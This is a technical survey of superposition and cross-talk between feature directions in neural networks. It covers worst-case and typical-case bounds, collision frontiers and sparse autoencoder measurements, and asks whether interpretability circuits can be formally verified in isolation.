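# Cross-talk from superposition and the verification of neural network circuits in isolation

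## What is a circuit, and what would it mean to verify one in isolation?

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A layer's activation is the list it produces on a given input, and its width, d, is the number of entries in that list. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a trained network by working out which properties of the input those numbers encode and how the network computes some properties from others. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as "the text is in French". A circuit is a part of the network that computes some features from others. Verifying a circuit in isolation means proving, by examining that circuit alone, that its output is correct whatever the rest of the network does.

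The main obstacle to verifying a circuit in isolation is cross-talk. A network can represent more features in a layer than the layer has entries. The encodings of those features then overlap, so a measurement of one feature also picks up a little of the others that are present.

### Activations as sums of directions

Most of the theory rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a layer stores its features additively. Each feature i has a feature direction $a_i$, a vector with d entries, and the activation on an input x is

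$$h(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + z_2(x)\,a_2 + \dots + z_F(x)\,a_F .$$

Here F is the number of features and $z_i(x)$ is the value of feature i, which is zero when the feature is absent. To get a value back out, one takes a readout: a linear measurement of the activation with some vector $b_i$. Multiplying out the sum gives

$$\langle b_i, h\rangle = \langle b_i, a_i\rangle\, z_i + \sum_{j\neq i} \langle b_i, a_j\rangle\, z_j .$$

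The first term is the signal. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the second term cross-talk, and many other papers call it interference.

Overlap between feature directions does no harm by itself, because interference depends on the angle between one feature's readout vector and another feature's direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates this with directions for "cat" and "happy" that meet at an acute angle. The readout for "cat" still works perfectly because its vector is at right angles to the "happy" direction.

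That no longer works once F exceeds d. The numbers $\langle b_i, a_j\rangle$ form an F × F matrix, and perfect readouts would make it the identity, which has rank F. But each entry is an inner product of vectors with d entries, so the matrix has rank at most d. No choice of directions and readouts can make it the identity, so some cross-talk must remain, and there are known lower bounds on how much. Representing more features than a layer has dimensions is called superposition.

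Superposition is easy to confuse with polysemanticity, in which a single neuron responds to unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described a neuron in an image classifier that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such a neuron suggests superposition but does not prove it. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features sit on two separate neurons, rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features with no cross-talk.

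### Three features in a plane

The smallest example with some geometry in it has three features and two dimensions. Place three vectors of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The inner product of any two is −1/2. If each feature's readout uses its own direction, then the readout of feature 1 is

$$r_1 = z_1 - \tfrac12 z_2 - \tfrac12 z_3 ,$$

and the other two follow the same pattern.

Suppose only feature 1 is active, with value 1. The three readouts are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. If feature values are never negative, a ReLU, a standard neural network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes both errors. Now suppose features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1. The readouts are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The ReLU removes the error in the third readout, but the first two are still half their correct values. If all three features are active with value 1, their vectors cancel and the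 activation is zero, the same as when no feature is active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

When two features are active, their values can still be recovered. Subtracting the smallest of the three readouts from each of them and multiplying by two thirds turns (1/2, 1/2, −1) into the correct values, (1, 1, 0). This works for any one or two active features with non-negative values. The number of features that can be active together therefore depends on the decoder as well as the geometry. Here the plain ReLU can handle one and the subtraction two, but no decoder can handle three.

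### Why sparsity makes superposition workable

Everything in the triangle depends on the sparsity level s, the number of features active at once. This number is plausibly small in language models, since a given sentence has very few of the properties that a sentence could have.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that neural networks can learn to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. They built networks small enough to inspect completely. Each artificial feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The networks were trained to compress the features linearly into fewer dimensions, then reconstruct them with the same weights, a bias and a ReLU. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were usually active kept the two most important at right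 angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it kept all five, and if they were equally important it arranged them as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU did not use superposition at any sparsity.

Their explanation also shows where the errors occur. They split the training loss according to how many features are active on an input. As features become rarer, inputs with at most one active feature dominate the loss. With five features, each active 5 per cent of the time, two or more coincide on only about 2 per cent of inputs. Training therefore strongly favours arrangements that work well on single features, where the ReLU filters out negative cross-talk, and only weakly penalises errors on combinations. Shi and colleagues give an example with two features pointing in opposite directions on a line. If each is active 1 per cent of the time, a ReLU decoder accounts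 for about 99 per cent of the variance in each. When both are active, the activation is zero and the decoder outputs zero for both.

A high average score is thus compatible with complete failure on a particular input, and sparse training tends to produce both together. This matters little to an interpretability researcher who wants to know what a layer usually represents, but it is a serious problem for a proof.

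### Circuits and their borders

Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network, consisting of features and the weighted connections between them. Many of the circuits they studied had fewer than a dozen features. In an image classifier, they traced how the network combines wheel and window detectors into a car detector, and curve detectors into a circle detector.

Superposition makes it hard to tell which connections belong to such a subgraph. If two layers both hold features in superposition, almost every feature in one has a nonzero effective weight to almost every feature in the next, whether or not the connection serves a purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call the part that serves no purpose interference weights. In their toy network, the useful and accidental weights overlapped in size, so deleting the small ones would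 not separate the two. They suggest that interference weights may be the main obstacle to moving from explaining a network's behaviour on one prompt to analysing its circuits in general.

They also think it quite likely that alignment research can ignore these weights, since the network gains nothing from them, though they are not fully convinced. That is a reasonable view of what a network is for, but it does not carry over to verification, because the connections an analyst leaves out of the diagram still act on the activations, and a theorem about the output has to account for them.

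### Proving the parts separately

Software and hardware engineers use compositional verification for systems too large to check whole. They prove each component correct under stated assumptions about its surroundings, then show that the other components satisfy those assumptions. A component's assumptions, and what it guarantees when they hold, make up its contract.

Verifying a circuit in isolation requires some assumption about its environment. In *Open Systems in TLA*, Abadi and Lamport (1994) observe that no system behaves as intended in a sufficiently hostile environment. Their example is an electronic circuit that expects a 0 or a 1 on each input line and instead receives a voltage of 1/2. The same fault occurs in the triangle when two features are active, because their readouts are 1/2 instead of 1.

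*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) gives the simplest rule for combining proofs. If component M₁ has property P whenever A holds, and component M₂ ensures A, then the whole system has P. According to the same paper, the hard part is finding an A that is weak enough for M₂ to ensure but strong enough to prove P for M₁. Circular assumptions, where each component relies on the other, can make this reasoning fail. Abadi and Lamport show that if each of two components keeps its output at 0 as long as the other does, both outputs stay at 0. But if each eventually outputs 1 provided the other does, it is possible that neither ever will. In a feedforward network, proofs can avoid this circularity by following the order of the layers.

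For a circuit inside a network, let u stand for the values of the features that the circuit takes as input, and c for the context, meaning everything else active in the network on that input. Let g(u) be the value that the circuit ought to compute and ŷ(u, c) the value that a readout of its output actually gives. The contract is

$$\text{for every allowed } u \text{ and every } c \in C:\quad |\hat y(u,c) - g(u)| < \varepsilon .$$

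The set of allowed contexts, C, is the "assume" half, and the bound ε is the "guarantee" half. Garg and colleagues use a definition of the same form for reading a single feature. They require the readout to come within ε of the true value for every input in a specified set.

That simplest case, in which the circuit does nothing except read feature i, shows what cross-talk does to a contract. Scale the readout so that $\langle b_i, a_i\rangle = 1$. The true value then cancels, and the contract becomes

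$$\Big|\sum_{j\neq i}\langle b_i,a_j\rangle\,z_j\Big| < \varepsilon \quad\text{for every } c \in C .$$

Feature i has dropped out, and the remaining statement is about how much each of the other features in the layer overlaps this readout and which of them can be active together. The "assume" half now covers the whole rest of the network.

One could shorten the assumption to "the total cross-talk on this circuit's inputs is below δ" and then prove things about the circuit without naming any other feature. But another proof would still have to show that the rest of the network keeps cross-talk below δ, and that proof has to cover every feature. Each circuit would also need a second guarantee, limiting the cross-talk that its own output causes elsewhere. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* avoids this difficulty because the neural network there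 is one of several components, and the others interact with it only through its inputs and outputs. Circuits in the same layer have no such boundary, because they write to the same d numbers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the general point that contracts are not enough if the interface between components fails to preserve the meanings on which the contracts depend, and a shared activation is such an interface.

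Some work already proves claims about circuits across a range of contexts. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), the method in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits that provably agree with the full model over a continuous region of inputs and proves that this agreement holds under bounded changes to activations, but so far only in small models.

### Three strengths of claim

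Everything now depends on C. Three choices matter, and they lead to very different theorems.

| Allowed contexts | What the proof must show | The triangle with ReLU readouts, values from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Every context | Error below ε for any combination of the other features | Fails: the error reaches 1, as large as the feature itself |
| Every context with at most s active features | Error below ε for any combination that respects the limit | Error 0 for s = 1, up to 1/2 for s = 2 |
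| Almost every context | Error below ε except with small probability δ | Error 0 on all but about 3 inputs in 10,000, if each feature is active independently 1 per cent of the time |

A guarantee that covers every context is the strongest kind, but superposition makes it very hard to get in a useful form. If feature values lie between −1 and 1, the worst-case cross-talk on a readout is the sum of the sizes of all its overlaps with other features. Olah and colleagues mention training dictionaries, which are tools for listing a network's features, with tens of millions of entries. Suppose ten million features each overlap a given readout by only 0.01. If every feature is fully active and every sign aligns, the cross-talk is 100,000 times the signal. No realistic input does this, but a bound over every context has to allow for it, so the bound is true but too loose to be informative.

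Limiting the context to at most s active features makes the bound much smaller. With ten other features active, the same overlaps add up to at most 0.1. This is still a worst-case bound, since it covers every combination of features within the limit, including combinations never observed. Garg and colleagues prove their theorems in this form. So does *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), whose definition of linear representation requires every input to have a sparse description. The theorems don't establish whether a trained network obeys such a limit on all inputs. That has to be tested empirically, and the obvious test is an input written to activate as many features as possible.

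Claims about almost every context are typical-case bounds, which rely on cross-talk terms having different signs and usually cancelling in part. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, finds that this reduces the sufficient width from roughly s² log F to roughly s log F. Vompa fixes a set of active features and bounds the chance of failure over a random draw of both the feature directions and the feature values. A trained network has one particular set of directions, so some sets of active features could still fail badly in it, even if each set has a small chance of failure averaged over possible networks.

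Probabilistic guarantees can also mislead or weaken when we combine proofs. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, counts a contract as satisfied whenever its assumption implies its guarantee, and estimates how often this happens. An implication is true whenever its assumption is false, so a contract whose assumption seldom holds can score close to 100 per cent while guaranteeing almost nothing. Small errors also accumulate. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes checking each step of an interpretation separately from checking the steps in sequence. If each step is right on 99 per cent of inputs, the separate checks alone allow failures on up to another 1 per cent of inputs with each added step, so after a hundred steps they guarantee nothing.

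The sparse guarantee implies the typical one: if the error is below ε whenever at most s features are active, and more than s are active with probability δ, then the error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The converse does not hold. A typical-case bound is relative to a distribution of inputs, and the rare cases it excludes may be the ones that matter. Vompa's example is "Christmas" and "December", features that occur together so often that overlap between their directions can even benefit a network, though it can cause errors in text about Christmas in July. Elhage and colleagues became interested in superposition because they wanted assurance that a model will never do certain things, and they asked for accounts that hold both on the full distribution of inputs and outside it.

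## How large can cross-talk get when other features are active?

The smallest possible ε in a circuit's contract depends on how small the individual overlaps can be made and how they add up when several features are active.

### The floor on pairwise cross-talk

Let $M_{ij} = \langle b_i, a_j\rangle$ be the amount that readout i picks up from feature j when that feature has value 1. The diagonal entry $M_{ii}$ is the readout's gain, its response to its own feature. The off-diagonal entries are cross-talk.

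A lower bound on cross-talk has to fix the gain, which is how strongly each readout responds to its own feature, because shrinking a readout also shrinks its cross-talk. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, show this with the triangle of three directions at 120 degrees. Multiplying the readout of feature 1 by 1/10 and the other two by 1/20 reduces the largest cross-talk entry from 1/2 to 1/20, but feature 1 then reads as 1/10 when it is fully active. Dividing each readout by its gain brings the largest entry back to 1/2. They also ran an optimiser that minimised cross-talk without constraining the gains. It drove the readouts almost to zero, and in 25 of 36 runs some gains became too small to divide by.

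Minimising squared error has a milder form of the same effect. Shi and colleagues show that when features vary independently with equal variance and their directions are spread evenly, the best linear readout has a squared error lower by a factor of F/d than a readout along each feature's own direction. It does this by shrinking its gain to d/F, so with 16 features per dimension an active feature reads as 1/16 of its true value. The cross-talk shrinks by the same factor, so it is no easier to tell whether the feature is active.

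With every gain set to 1, the floor is

$$\frac{1}{F(F-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} M_{ij}^2 \;\ge\; \frac{F-d}{d\,(F-1)} .$$

The proof is short. The trace of M, the sum of its diagonal entries, is F. Because M has rank at most d, it has at most d nonzero singular values $\sigma_k$, and the trace of a matrix never exceeds the sum of its singular values. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the sum of d numbers to $\sqrt d$ times the square root of the sum of their squares, and the squared singular values add up to the sum of all the squared entries. So

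$$F = \operatorname{tr} M \;\le\; \sum_k \sigma_k \;\le\; \sqrt d\,\Big(\sum_k \sigma_k^2\Big)^{1/2} = \sqrt d\,\Big(\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Squaring both sides shows that the squared entries add up to at least F²/d. The diagonal contributes F, so the squared cross-talk terms add up to at least F(F − d)/d. Dividing by the F(F − 1) off-diagonal entries gives the lower bound on the mean squared cross-talk.

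At least one entry must be as large in absolute value as the root mean square, which is at least about $1/\sqrt d$ when F is much larger than d. Halving this minimum overlap therefore takes about four times the width. The triangle has F = 3 and d = 2, so its mean square must be at least 1/4, and its overlaps of −1/2 meet that bound exactly.

Random directions come close to the floor. The mean squared overlap of two random unit vectors is 1/d, which is (F − 1)/(F − d) times the floor, or about 1.07 times at 16 features per dimension. The gap almost disappears if each feature has the best unit-gain readout for the given directions. Borobia and colleagues therefore argue that closeness to the floor is not evidence that training has found a clever arrangement.

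Meeting the floor also doesn't show that the features are readable. Their example repeats a set of d perpendicular directions several times. The repeated set meets the floor exactly, but no method can distinguish features that share a direction. A proof about one circuit needs a limit on the largest overlaps, and the floor only limits an average.

### From pairs to sums

The standard measure of overlap is coherence, written μ, which is the largest absolute overlap between any two unit-length feature directions. If s features are active with values between −1 and 1, and each readout uses its own feature's direction, the cross-talk on any readout is at most sμ. The cross-talk comes close to that limit when the active features all overlap the readout by about μ and all shift it in the same direction.

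Active features drawn at random rarely line up like this. Their overlaps have a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$ and mixed signs, so they partly cancel. If the $s$ terms are independent, their variances add, and their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s/d}$. Typical cross-talk therefore grows like $\sqrt s$, while the worst case grows like $s$.

Better directions or better readouts cannot remove either kind of growth. For the typical case, Borobia and colleagues average over all sets of s active features, each with value 1. With any directions and any unit-gain linear readouts, the mean squared error per feature is at least

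$$\frac{s\,(F-s)(F-d)}{d\,F\,(F-1)},$$

which is close to s/d when F is much larger than both s and d.

For the worst case, Garg and colleagues prove that linear readouts can stay within a fixed error ε on every input with at most s active features only if the width d is at least of order $\frac{s^2}{\log s}\log\frac{F}{s}$. Their proof uses Noga Alon's theorem that a matrix with ones on its diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank. M has rank at most d, and so does any block of M formed from the same set of rows and columns. If d is too small, every group of F/(4s + 1) features must therefore contain a pair with cross-talk above ε/s. Turán's theorem, which limits how many edges a graph can have without containing a large clique, then implies that there are enough of these pairs for some readout to be in at least 2s of them. At least s of that readout's cross-talk terms have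 the same sign, so activating the s corresponding features together pushes its error above ε.

This argument uses only the rank of M, so it holds for every arrangement of directions and every choice of readout vectors. It guarantees a bad readout for at least one feature, but the others may be much easier to read.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer of width d = 4,096 has F = 65,536 features, or 16 per dimension. The features have random unit directions, every active feature has the value 1, and each feature is read along its own direction. A feature counts as present when its readout exceeds 1/2, halfway between the correct values of 0 and 1. A false reading is an absent feature whose readout exceeds 1/2.

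**One overlap.** The standard deviation of an overlap is $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$, or 0.0156. The floor is $\sqrt{15/65535}$, or 0.0151.

With thirty random features active, the cross-talk on an absent feature's readout has standard deviation $\sqrt{30}/64 = 0.0856$. The threshold is 0.5/0.0856 = 5.84 standard deviations away, and a normal variable exceeds that with probability 2.6 × 10⁻⁹. There are 65,506 absent features, so the expected number of false readings per input is 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 6,000 inputs. Missed features are rarer, at about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per input.

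With a hundred random features active, the standard deviation rises to 10/64 = 0.156, so the threshold is only 3.2 standard deviations away. Each absent feature has a 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ probability of exceeding it, which gives about 45 false readings per input across the 65,436 absent features. Nearly a third of the features that the rule marks as active are therefore absent.

Nine active features are enough to force a false reading of a typical absent feature, if they are the nine that overlap it most. To reach 1/2, the overlaps must add up to 0.5 × 64 = 32 standard deviations of a single overlap. The largest of 65,535 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 4.3 standard deviations, the second about 4.1 and the ninth about 3.6. The eight largest add up to about 31.1, which is slightly too little, and the nine largest add up to about 34.7.

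| Active features | Standard deviation of cross-talk, random set | False readings per input, random set | Cross-talk on a typical target, worst set of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.047 | fewer than 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.54 |
| 30 | 0.086 | about 1 in 6,000 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.156 | about 45 | 5.1 |

The first row shows the gap most clearly. Nine random features essentially never cause a false reading, while nine chosen ones usually can.

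Raising the threshold reduces errors when the active features are random, but makes it easier for a chosen set to cause a miss. With 30 random features active, false readings are much more common than misses, so raising the threshold to 0.6 cuts the total error rate more than fivefold. But an active feature is then missed if its reading drops by only 0.4, and seven features chosen for their negative overlaps can cause that drop.

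The largest overlap among all 2.1 billion pairs in this layer is about 0.097, so the bound sμ guarantees correct readings for any set of about five active features. For random sets, the calculation above treats the cross-talk as normally distributed. Vompa tested that approximation on a range of smaller dictionaries, with 40,000 random trials per setting, and it closely matched the observed failure rate when failures were rare. Vompa also proved that, without noise, the probability of failure is at most $2F\exp(-d\varepsilon^2/2s)$. With ε = 1/2, this bound is about 0.5 per cent for 30 active features, which is well above the normal estimate but still useful. For 100 active features it is nearly 800, which is vacuous because a probability cannot exceed 1.

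### One dictionary for every input

Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a long sparse vector from a small number of linear measurements, distinguishes these two kinds of guarantee. *Quantizing Heavy-tailed Data in Statistical Estimation* (2022) describes a uniform guarantee as one that covers all signals of interest with a single random draw of the measurement matrix. A non-uniform guarantee covers only one signal, fixed before the draw, so a new signal requires a new matrix. Researchers in the field prefer uniform guarantees because applications usually reuse one matrix for every signal.

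In a neural network, the feature directions act as the measurement matrix, and training fixes them once. The recovery theorem in *Sparsity and Parallel Acquisition* (2016) is non-uniform, and so are the conditions for recovering a fixed sparse signal in Ayaz and Rauhut's *Nonuniform Sparse Recovery with Subgaussian Matrices* (2010). Uniform and non-uniform theorems can both be true of the same matrices, but they differ in the order of their quantifiers. A non-uniform theorem guarantees that nearly all matrices work for any given active set, while a uniform theorem guarantees that nearly all matrices work for every active set at once.

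In the worked example, there are about 10¹¹² ways to choose 30 features out of 65,536. If one set in 6,000 causes a false reading, about 10¹⁰⁸ sets do. To rule them all out with the same coherence argument, every overlap would have to be below 1/60. By the constants in Garg and colleagues' proof, random directions would then need a width of about 160,000. That is more than twice the number of features, so the layer could give each feature its own dimension.

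The alternative is to keep the dictionary fixed and treat the active set as random. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes a theorem of this kind, which needs much milder conditions on coherence than a uniform guarantee does. Uniform guarantees are limited by what the book calls the square-root bottleneck. Coherence cannot fall much below $1/\sqrt d$, so the condition $s\mu < 1/2$ can hold for at most about $\sqrt d/2$ active features, which is 33 in the example even for ideal directions. The book also warns that treating the active set of a real signal as random is generally hard to justify. That objection applies strongly to language, because the features active in a text such as a recipe come from a narrow range of related topics.

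### The collision frontier

So far each readout has used a feature's own direction and a fixed threshold. A better-chosen readout might work correctly with more features active, and Borobia and colleagues calculate the exact maximum for any given dictionary. They consider every linear rule that compares a weighted sum of the activation's entries with a threshold. Such a rule detects feature i at sparsity s if it correctly classifies feature i as active or inactive on every input with at most s active features, where each feature is 0 or 1.

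No linear rule can separate activations that contain feature i from those that lack it if some weighted average of the first group equals a weighted average of the second. A linear rule's score on a weighted average of activations is the same weighted average of their scores, so the rule would have to place the shared point on both sides of its threshold. If no two such averages coincide, a separating rule exists by the hyperplane separation theorem.

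To look for a coincidence, write the direction of feature i as a combination of the others, with coefficients between −1 and 1, and move the negative terms to the other side:

$$a_i + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j^-\, a_j \;=\; \sum_{j\neq i} z_j^+\, a_j .$$

Here $z_j^+$ is the positive part of a coefficient and $z_j^-$ the size of its negative part. The left side is an average activation with feature i present, and the sets in that average contain $1+\sum_j z_j^-$ active features on average. The right side leaves feature i out and uses $\sum_j z_j^+$. The collision frontier $\kappa_i$ is the smallest value that the larger of those two counts can take:

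$$\kappa_i = \min_z\, \max\Big(\sum_j z_j^+,\; 1+\sum_j z_j^-\Big).$$

A linear rule can detect feature i on all inputs with up to s active features exactly when $\kappa_i > s$. If the frontier is 7.4, a rule exists for up to 7 active features but not for 8. The minimisation is a linear programme, a standard optimisation problem that software can solve exactly, and one run per feature gives the answer for every value of s.

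In the triangle, the only way to write $a_1$ in terms of the other directions is $a_1 = -a_2 - a_3$. Both coefficients are negative, so the two counts are 0 and 3, and the frontier is 3. A linear rule can therefore detect feature 1 with up to two features active. A threshold of 1/4 works, since the readout is at least 1/2 when feature 1 is present and at most 0 when it is absent. With all three active, the directions sum to zero, the same as when no feature is active, so no rule can detect feature 1.

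Anyone can check a failure without trusting the solver. The collision is a list of active sets and their weights. A checker adds up the directions for each set, takes the two weighted averages and confirms that they are equal. By Radon's theorem, a collision never needs more than d + 2 activations. The two sides usually average over several inputs, no two of which need to share an activation, so a nonlinear decoder may still be able to tell them all apart.

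The frontier also depends on how weakly a feature can be active. A feature with a value close to zero is almost indistinguishable from an absent one, so Borobia and colleagues require a minimum value for active features. The frontier describes the worst case, so it does not depend on how often each combination of features occurs.

The number of dimensions alone limits the frontier. Any d + 2 points in d dimensions include two separate groups that can be given positive weights so that the groups have the same weighted sum and the same total weight. If the weights are scaled so that the largest is 1, all of them together add up to at most d + 2, so each group's weights add up to at most (d + 2)/2. The feature i with the largest weight therefore collides at (d + 2)/2 active features. Borobia and colleagues conclude that a dictionary with more than d + 1 features cannot support linear detection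 of every feature when more than about d/2 are active.

Another of their results gives a much lower ceiling when F is large. It uses the leverage $h_i$ of a feature, a number between 0 and 1 that is low when the other directions can easily imitate that feature's direction. The smallest total squared cross-talk that a unit-gain readout of feature i can have is $1/h_i - 1$, and the leverages of all the features add up to d. For any feature whose leverage does not exceed one half, the frontier satisfies

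$$(\kappa_i-1)^2 \;\le\; \frac{h_i}{1-h_i}\,(F-1) .$$

The average leverage is d/F, so some feature has leverage at most d/F. If F is at least 2d, substituting this value into the bound limits the number of active features to about $1+\sqrt{dF/(F-d)}$ if that feature is always to be detected. This limit is close to $\sqrt d$ when features greatly outnumber dimensions, which matches the nearly quadratic width requirement of Garg and colleagues. For the layer in the worked example, the limit is 67 active features, compared with about 2,048 from counting dimensions. With 68 features active, every dictionary of that shape contains a feature that no linear rule can always detect.

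More features can be active at once if the active set is random. For d² random directions, Borobia and colleagues prove that a threshold at 1/2 recovers the entire active set with probability at least 1 − d⁻¹⁰, as long as s is below a constant times d/log d and the width is large enough. For large d, this limit is far above $\sqrt d$. The probability is over the random draw of both the dictionary and the active set, and Borobia and colleagues state that a version for a fixed dictionary needs conditions that a trained one may not meet.

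The constant is small. In their simulations with d² features, they achieved exact recovery in 95 per cent of trials with 1 active feature at width 128 and 8 at width 1,024, where the dictionary held more than a million features. They draw no scaling law from the four widths they tested, because a straight line fits the results almost as well as d/log d. They also note that the widest setting had only 50 trials, too few to certify a 95 per cent success rate.

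### Measurements on released dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders are small networks trained to write a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a long learned list, called a dictionary. Borobia and colleagues measured 24 of these dictionaries, along with 16 weight matrices from a hybrid language model that pose the same kind of problem. For each of the 40, they computed the mean squared cross-talk under the best possible unit-gain readouts, divided it by the floor, and compared the result with that of a random dictionary of the same shape.

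All 40 released dictionaries had more squared cross-talk than their random counterparts. The random ones came within 0.05 per cent of the floor, while the released ones exceeded it by between 0.55 and 20 per cent. The average effect is modest, since 20 per cent more squared cross-talk is about 10 per cent more typical cross-talk. The excess comes from uneven leverage, meaning that a few features are much easier than the rest to approximate with combinations of other directions.

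Uneven leverage matters more in the worst case. The leverage bound gives a number of active features at which some feature must become undetectable by any linear rule. For the released dictionaries, that number ranged from 13 to 45, which is 4 to 40 lower than for the matching random dictionaries. The released dictionaries normally use 50 or 64 features per input, so each has at least one feature with no reliable linear detector in normal use. This is mostly due to their shape, because random dictionaries of most of these shapes also fail by then. Failures may also occur before the bound is reached. In one small trained network, the bound guaranteed failure by 11 active features, but the measured frontier was 4.

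Training an autoencoder might produce uneven leverage whatever it is applied to. This can be tested with autoencoders that the research group EleutherAI trained with the same recipe on ten layers of SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, and on the same layers of a copy with random weights. The dictionaries from the random copy exceeded the floor by 0.4 to 0.7 per cent. Those from the trained model exceeded it by 1 to 14 per cent, and by more than the random copy's in every layer. So the excess seems to come from what the model has learned, although the authors know of only one such pair of dictionary sets.

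The excess depended much more on the layer a dictionary came from than on the dictionary's size. For the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, it was 20 per cent at layer 17 and 1.8 per cent at layer 30. For Pythia-160m, it stayed at about 7 per cent across three dictionaries ranging from 5 to 85 features per dimension.

Borobia and colleagues caution that some autoencoder features never activate on real data, yet their directions still affect the leverage of all the others, so two autoencoders that behave identically can receive different scores. The excess cross-talk and the failure threshold are both computed from the same leverage values, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They also did not test whether earlier failure affects the reconstruction, steering or attribution tasks for which people use these dictionaries.

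### Measurements on small trained networks

The paper also reports results from 400 small networks, trained so that one condition could be varied at a time. Each network had d neurons and had to apply a ReLU separately to each of its F sparse inputs, where F was usually 2d. Some networks minimised squared error, and others minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises a few large mistakes more heavily. The table gives the frontier of the worst feature in networks with F = 2d.

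| Width d | Fourth-power loss | Squared-error loss | Untrained random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.49 | 1.00 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 6.02 | 1.00 | 4.43 |
| 200 | 8.04 | 1.01 | 6.24 |
| 400 | 10.51 | 1.07 | 8.91 |

In a network of width 400 trained with fourth-power loss, each of the 800 features had a linear rule that could detect it on every input with up to 10 active features. Before running that width, the authors had predicted a frontier of 10.79 from the three smaller widths. In networks trained with squared-error loss, no linear rule could detect the worst feature on every input once two features could be active. The feature directions in those networks had very different lengths, and a short direction is easy to reproduce as an average of others.

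The frontier depends strongly on how many features share the layer. At width 200, doubling the number of features to 4d lowered it from 8.04 to 5.62. The frontier was far below d/2 at every width. Across the four widths, the frontier of random directions grew almost exactly like $\sqrt d$, as expected from the leverage bound, and the frontier of the trained networks grew a little more slowly. The advantage of trained networks over random directions rose from 1.33 features at width 50 to 1.80 at width 200, then fell to 1.60 at width 400. It is unclear whether the drop reflects a real limit or too few training steps for the widest networks.

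These results describe worst cases in one family of toy tasks. The networks in the experiments were trained on continuous inputs, while the frontier uses features that are either on or off. The networks are also too small to predict the size of the effect in a deployed language model. The linear programmes are another practical limit, since they took a few hours for the networks with 800 features. The paper does not apply them to the released dictionaries, which have between 4,084 and 65,536 features. The paper's first version stated the leverage bound for all features, but the bound is false for some features with leverage above 1/2. The current version corrects this and includes a counterexample.

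### What nonlinear decoders gain

Adding a bias and an activation function to each readout helps little in the worst case. Garg and colleagues show that their lower bound also holds when features are either on or off and each readout only has to classify a feature as present or absent. If a linear score is higher for an input without the feature than for one with it, applying a ReLU or similar function to that score cannot classify both inputs correctly. Such functions can still help greatly on average, as when a ReLU removes the negative cross-talk from a single active feature.

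Much larger gains come from decoders that consider all the features together. Basis pursuit, the standard example in compressed sensing, finds all the sets of feature values that would produce the observed activation and picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. For suitable directions, it recovers every combination of at most s active features exactly, at a width of order s log(F/s). In the worked example with 30 active features, s ln(F/s) is about 230, which is well below 4,096 dimensions even after multiplying by a moderate constant. This guarantee is uniform, so it covers deliberately chosen active sets as well as random ones.

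The directions must satisfy the restricted isometry property, which requires every combination of a small number of features to keep roughly its original length when the layer compresses it. This ensures that different sparse inputs produce different activations. If two produced the same activation, their difference would have at most 2s nonzero values and would compress to zero, violating the property. Random directions satisfy the property with high probability at the widths above.

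Trained directions may not satisfy this condition, which is hard to check for a particular matrix. Borobia and colleagues say the null space property, a closely related condition that also guarantees recovery by basis pursuit, is hard to check too. Their frontier is easier to compute because it addresses a weaker question about one feature at a time.

Iterative decoders such as matching pursuit correct for cross-talk in steps. Matching pursuit finds the feature with the strongest readout, subtracts its contribution from the activation and reads the remainder, which no longer contains that feature's cross-talk. An early mistake can spoil later steps. Vompa compared several iterative methods as encoders for sparse autoencoders and measured how much a model's prediction loss rose when its activations were replaced with the reconstructions. On the language model Qwen3-4B, the increase was 0.100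 with an ordinary one-step encoder and 0.041 with matching pursuit. With a method that updates all the features at once, it was 0.098 after four steps and 0.132 after sixteen. On the vision model CLIP, both iterative methods cut the increase by more than half. Vompa attributes the difference to the few very large feature values in language models, which matching pursuit can remove first.

These results show that an activation can contain much more recoverable information than linear readouts can extract. But a guarantee about a circuit depends on the decoder that the network itself applies. A neuron in the next layer applies an activation function to one weighted sum of its inputs, so the limits on linear readouts apply to it directly. To do better, the network has to use more neurons or layers to clean up its features, which is called error correction.

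## How can a layer compute with features that share neurons?

A layer that only stores features passes on what earlier layers computed. A circuit has to produce new features, which a linear readout cannot do at any layer width.

Take two features whose values are 0 or 1, and ask for their AND, which is 1 when both are active and 0 otherwise. The activation is a sum of feature directions, so the readings of any linear readout r obey

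$$r(\text{both}) = r(\text{first alone}) + r(\text{second alone}) - r(\text{neither}),$$

even if the readout includes a constant. If every reading is within ε of the correct value, the left side is above 1 − ε and the right side is below 3ε, so ε must exceed 1/4. This is true even when the two directions are perpendicular. Shi and colleagues therefore treat storing features and computing new ones as separate problems. For some families of sparse tasks, they report, a network of fixed depth needs more width to compute the results than a layer needs to store them.

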